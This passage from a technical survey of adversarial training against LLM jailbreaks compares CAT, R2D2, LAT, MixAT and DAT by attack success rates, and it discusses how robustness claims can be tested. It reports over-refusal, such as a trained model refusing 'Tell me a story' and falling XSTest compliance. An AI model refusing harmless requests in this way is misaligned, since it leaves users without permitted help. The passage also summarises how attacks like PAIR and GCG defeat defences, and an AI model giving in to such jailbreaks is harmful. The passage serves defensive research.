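The paper's text gives 40% for R2D2 under PAIR. Training on perturbed embeddings clearly helped against attacks that use real text, but unevenly, since PAIR still succeeded on most requests to Mistral. Zero successes in 40 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%. A fourth attack succeeded on 17.5% of requests to the same CAPO-trained Phi-3-mini.

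The perturbations themselves caused the improvement. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with the CAPO loss but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. Over all of training, CAPO needed about 300 times fewer passes than R2D2, and CAT about 700 times fewer.

The last column of the table shows why models need a separate test for needless refusal. The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", apparently because its harmful training examples were phrased as commands. Standard knowledge tests did not reveal this because they usually leave out the chat format in which people use the model.

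### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack deeper into the network. Write f for the layers up to some point and g for the rest, so that f(x) is the list of activations that the prompt produces there. Sheshadri and colleagues' version is

$$\min_\theta\sum_i L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i^*),\,y_i\big),\qquad \delta_i^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\,\hat y_i\big)$$

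The attacker steers the activations towards the harmful reply ŷ, and the defender trains the model to give the safe reply y anyway. Earlier versions of LAT only steered the model away from good answers, which gave much worse protection against some attacks in tests by Sheshadri and colleagues. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own budget, and only at the prompt positions. They chose inner layers because these represent more abstract features, so training there might remove a harmful capability that ordinary fine-tuning only suppresses.

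On Llama-3-8B they combined latent and embedding perturbations:

| Training of Llama-3-8B | PAIR succeeds | GCG succeeds | Highest of six attacks | Knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 19.7% | 48.8% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 3.9% | 14.3% | 63.9% |
| With both perturbations | 3.3% | 0.9% | 6.8% | 61.3% |

The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. The comparison doesn't show how much the latent perturbations contributed, because the last row adds embedding and latent perturbations at once. The Llama-2 experiments also tested embedding perturbations alone, and there adding latent ones gave the best robustness on average.

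### The worst of several attacks

Dékány and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, tested these methods more strictly. They counted a request as lost if at least one of seven attacks succeeded, much as Athalye and colleagues had recommended for images. They also measured compliance on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful at first sight. These are their results for Zephyr 7B:

| Training | Best single attack | At least one attack | XSTest requests answered |
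|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 55.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| LAT | 85.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Reworded requests only | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG examples | 5.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

CAT looks much weaker in these tests than in the original ones, partly because different attacks succeeded on different requests. LAT's result depends heavily on the model and the training run. At least one attack succeeded on 40.0% of requests for one LAT version of Llama-3-8B and on 67.5% for another.

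MixAT changes the perturbation set. It starts from reworded versions of the harmful request, R(x), and places the embedding ball around those:

$$S_{\text{MixAT}}(x)=\{E(x')+\delta:\ x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

Training on the reworded requests and on the ball separately left 22.5% of requests open to attack. Combining them in one perturbation therefore seems to help, although with so few requests a difference of 7.5 points could be chance. MixAT can also make a model answer fewer requests, and the size of the drop varies by model. Llama-3-8B answered 98.0% of the XSTest requests before MixAT training and only 40.0% after.

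Models that withstand elaborate attacks may still fail on simple rewordings, which an attacker needn't optimise for any particular model. Hu and colleagues attribute these remaining failures to the outer expectation. They argue that earlier methods handled the maximum around each training prompt but had too few prompts to represent natural language. Their method, DAT, uses a diffusion language model to generate varied prompts for known harmful replies, keeps 1,600 of them, and applies CAT to each.

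Hu and colleagues prove that if generated prompts differ from real ones by at most τ on average, in total variation distance, and the loss never exceeds M, then the adversarial losses on generated and real prompts differ by at most 2Mτ. With M = 1 and τ = 0.1, an adversarial loss of 0.05 on generated prompts means the loss on real ones could be as high as 0.25. The proof assumes a value for τ, which is hard to measure because nobody knows the real distribution. They also report considerably better robustness than earlier methods.

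### The gap between the ball and the text

A guarantee over an embedding ball would provide little assurance about text. In the one-number example, the highest value in a ball of radius 0.5 around the current token is 2.27, at z = 0.41. Training defends against this point even though there is no token there for a user to type. It doesn't defend against the token at −1, which a user can type and which has a value of 3, because that token lies outside the ball.

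Real models have the same problem. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε for Mistral to 5% of the average size of a token's embedding. Unless another token lies that close to one in the prompt, the only text in the ball is the original prompt. The perturbation also keeps the number of tokens fixed, so every prompt with more or fewer tokens lies outside the ball. For images, a guarantee over S covers every smaller set inside it, but here the ball contains almost none of the prompts the defender cares about.

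The evidence that this protection carries over to text is therefore experimental. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. But their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a comparison of only four models, all versions of Gemma. Embedding-space PGD helped older text classifiers less. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, it raised accuracy under four text attacks by only two to six points.

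Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a first theoretical explanation. They study a simplified linear transformer that reads N worked examples of a regression problem and predicts the next value. The attacker may move the inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ each. After training with an embedding budget ε, the error under this attack is at most of the order of

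$$\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}+\text{constant}$$

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger ε lowers the bound if the σᵢ stay the same, so training in embedding space can help against changes to the input.

The effect may be tiny at realistic budgets. Fu and Wang's experiments use ε = 0.05, whose fourth power is about 0.000006. If the smallest singular value is 1, this lowers the first term by less than a thousandth of a percent. The proof also covers only inputs that vary continuously, so it doesn't deal with the jump between tokens.

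Because the bound worsens when singular values are very large or very small, Fu and Wang modified CAT by penalising their spread. On Qwen2.5-7B, one attack's success rate fell from 17.8% to 6.6% with little loss of answer quality. On Vicuna 7B, quality improved greatly but all six attacks succeeded more often, and on Llama-3.1-8B quality fell without a clear gain in robustness. Fu and Wang had also lowered the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which by itself could improve quality and weaken the defence. Varying the penalty between 0.2 and 1.0 made no consistent difference, so the penalty's own contribution is uncertain.

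According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), Fu and colleagues found in a 2025 theoretical analysis that training on adversarial suffixes (text added to the end of a prompt) protects against quadratically longer ones. Doubling the length used in training would then roughly quadruple the length covered. Training on a small set S would therefore help against a larger one, but only among suffixes.

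Researchers continue to build on these approximations. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) still presents embedding perturbations as a way to avoid the computation needed to generate adversarial text. The published experiments mostly use open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the largest current systems.

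### Judging a defence that never stated its S

An attack breaks a defence only if it refutes something the developer claimed. The CAT, LAT and MixAT papers each define a perturbation set for training but report test results for a list of attacks. If a developer claims only that GCG succeeded on 5% of requests, a new attack that succeeds on 90% does not refute the claim. If the developer also calls the model "robust to jailbreaks", S is most naturally read as the set of all prompts a user can type, and the new attack refutes that broader claim.

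The attacker's access matters too. Xhonneux and colleagues found that an embedding attack with no limit on ε defeated every model they trained. This result matters for a model whose weights anyone can download, but it doesn't refute a claim about typed prompts, because users of a hosted model can't enter embeddings directly.

Evaluators who can't define S can limit other parts of the problem, for example by fixing a list of forbidden outcomes for the judge to look for. JailbreakBench, described in Robey (2024), *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, lists 100 such behaviours in ten categories. Robey compared six automated judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators.

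A second option is a budget on the number of queries, which JailbreakBench also reports for each attack. The claim then covers every attack that succeeds within, say, 1,000 queries. Athalye and colleagues rejected limits on an attacker's computation for image classifiers, but the operator of a hosted model can count and restrict queries. The budget still has to be realistic. In Robey's tests, PAIR took an average of 34 seconds and about three cents to find a successful prompt.

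As with randomised image defences, anyone making the claim must also state how they count repeated tries. Fu and Wang sent each adversarial prompt five times and averaged the results, which gave GCG a success rate of 12.6% against the CAT-trained Vicuna. The share of prompts that succeeded at least once could be anywhere from 12.6%, if every successful prompt worked all five times, to 63%, if each worked only once.

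Expert red-teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, can search parts of S that automated attacks miss. Sheshadri and colleagues found working jailbreaks for their Llama-3 models by hand, even though automated attacks rarely succeeded. But the result depends on the experts' skill and time, so a failure to find a jailbreak is hard to compare across models.

A developer could combine these limits in one testable claim: an attacker who has 1,000 queries and can type any prompt succeeds on at most 5% of 100 listed behaviours, as judged by people, while the model answers at least 95% of a stated set of harmless requests. An attack within those limits that succeeds on half of the behaviours would break the defence, even though nobody has listed the contents of S. The attacks used to test such a claim still have to be adapted to the defence. In a 2025 study, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues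 found that such attacks defeated most of the published language-model defences they examined, many of which had shown very low attack success in their original evaluations.
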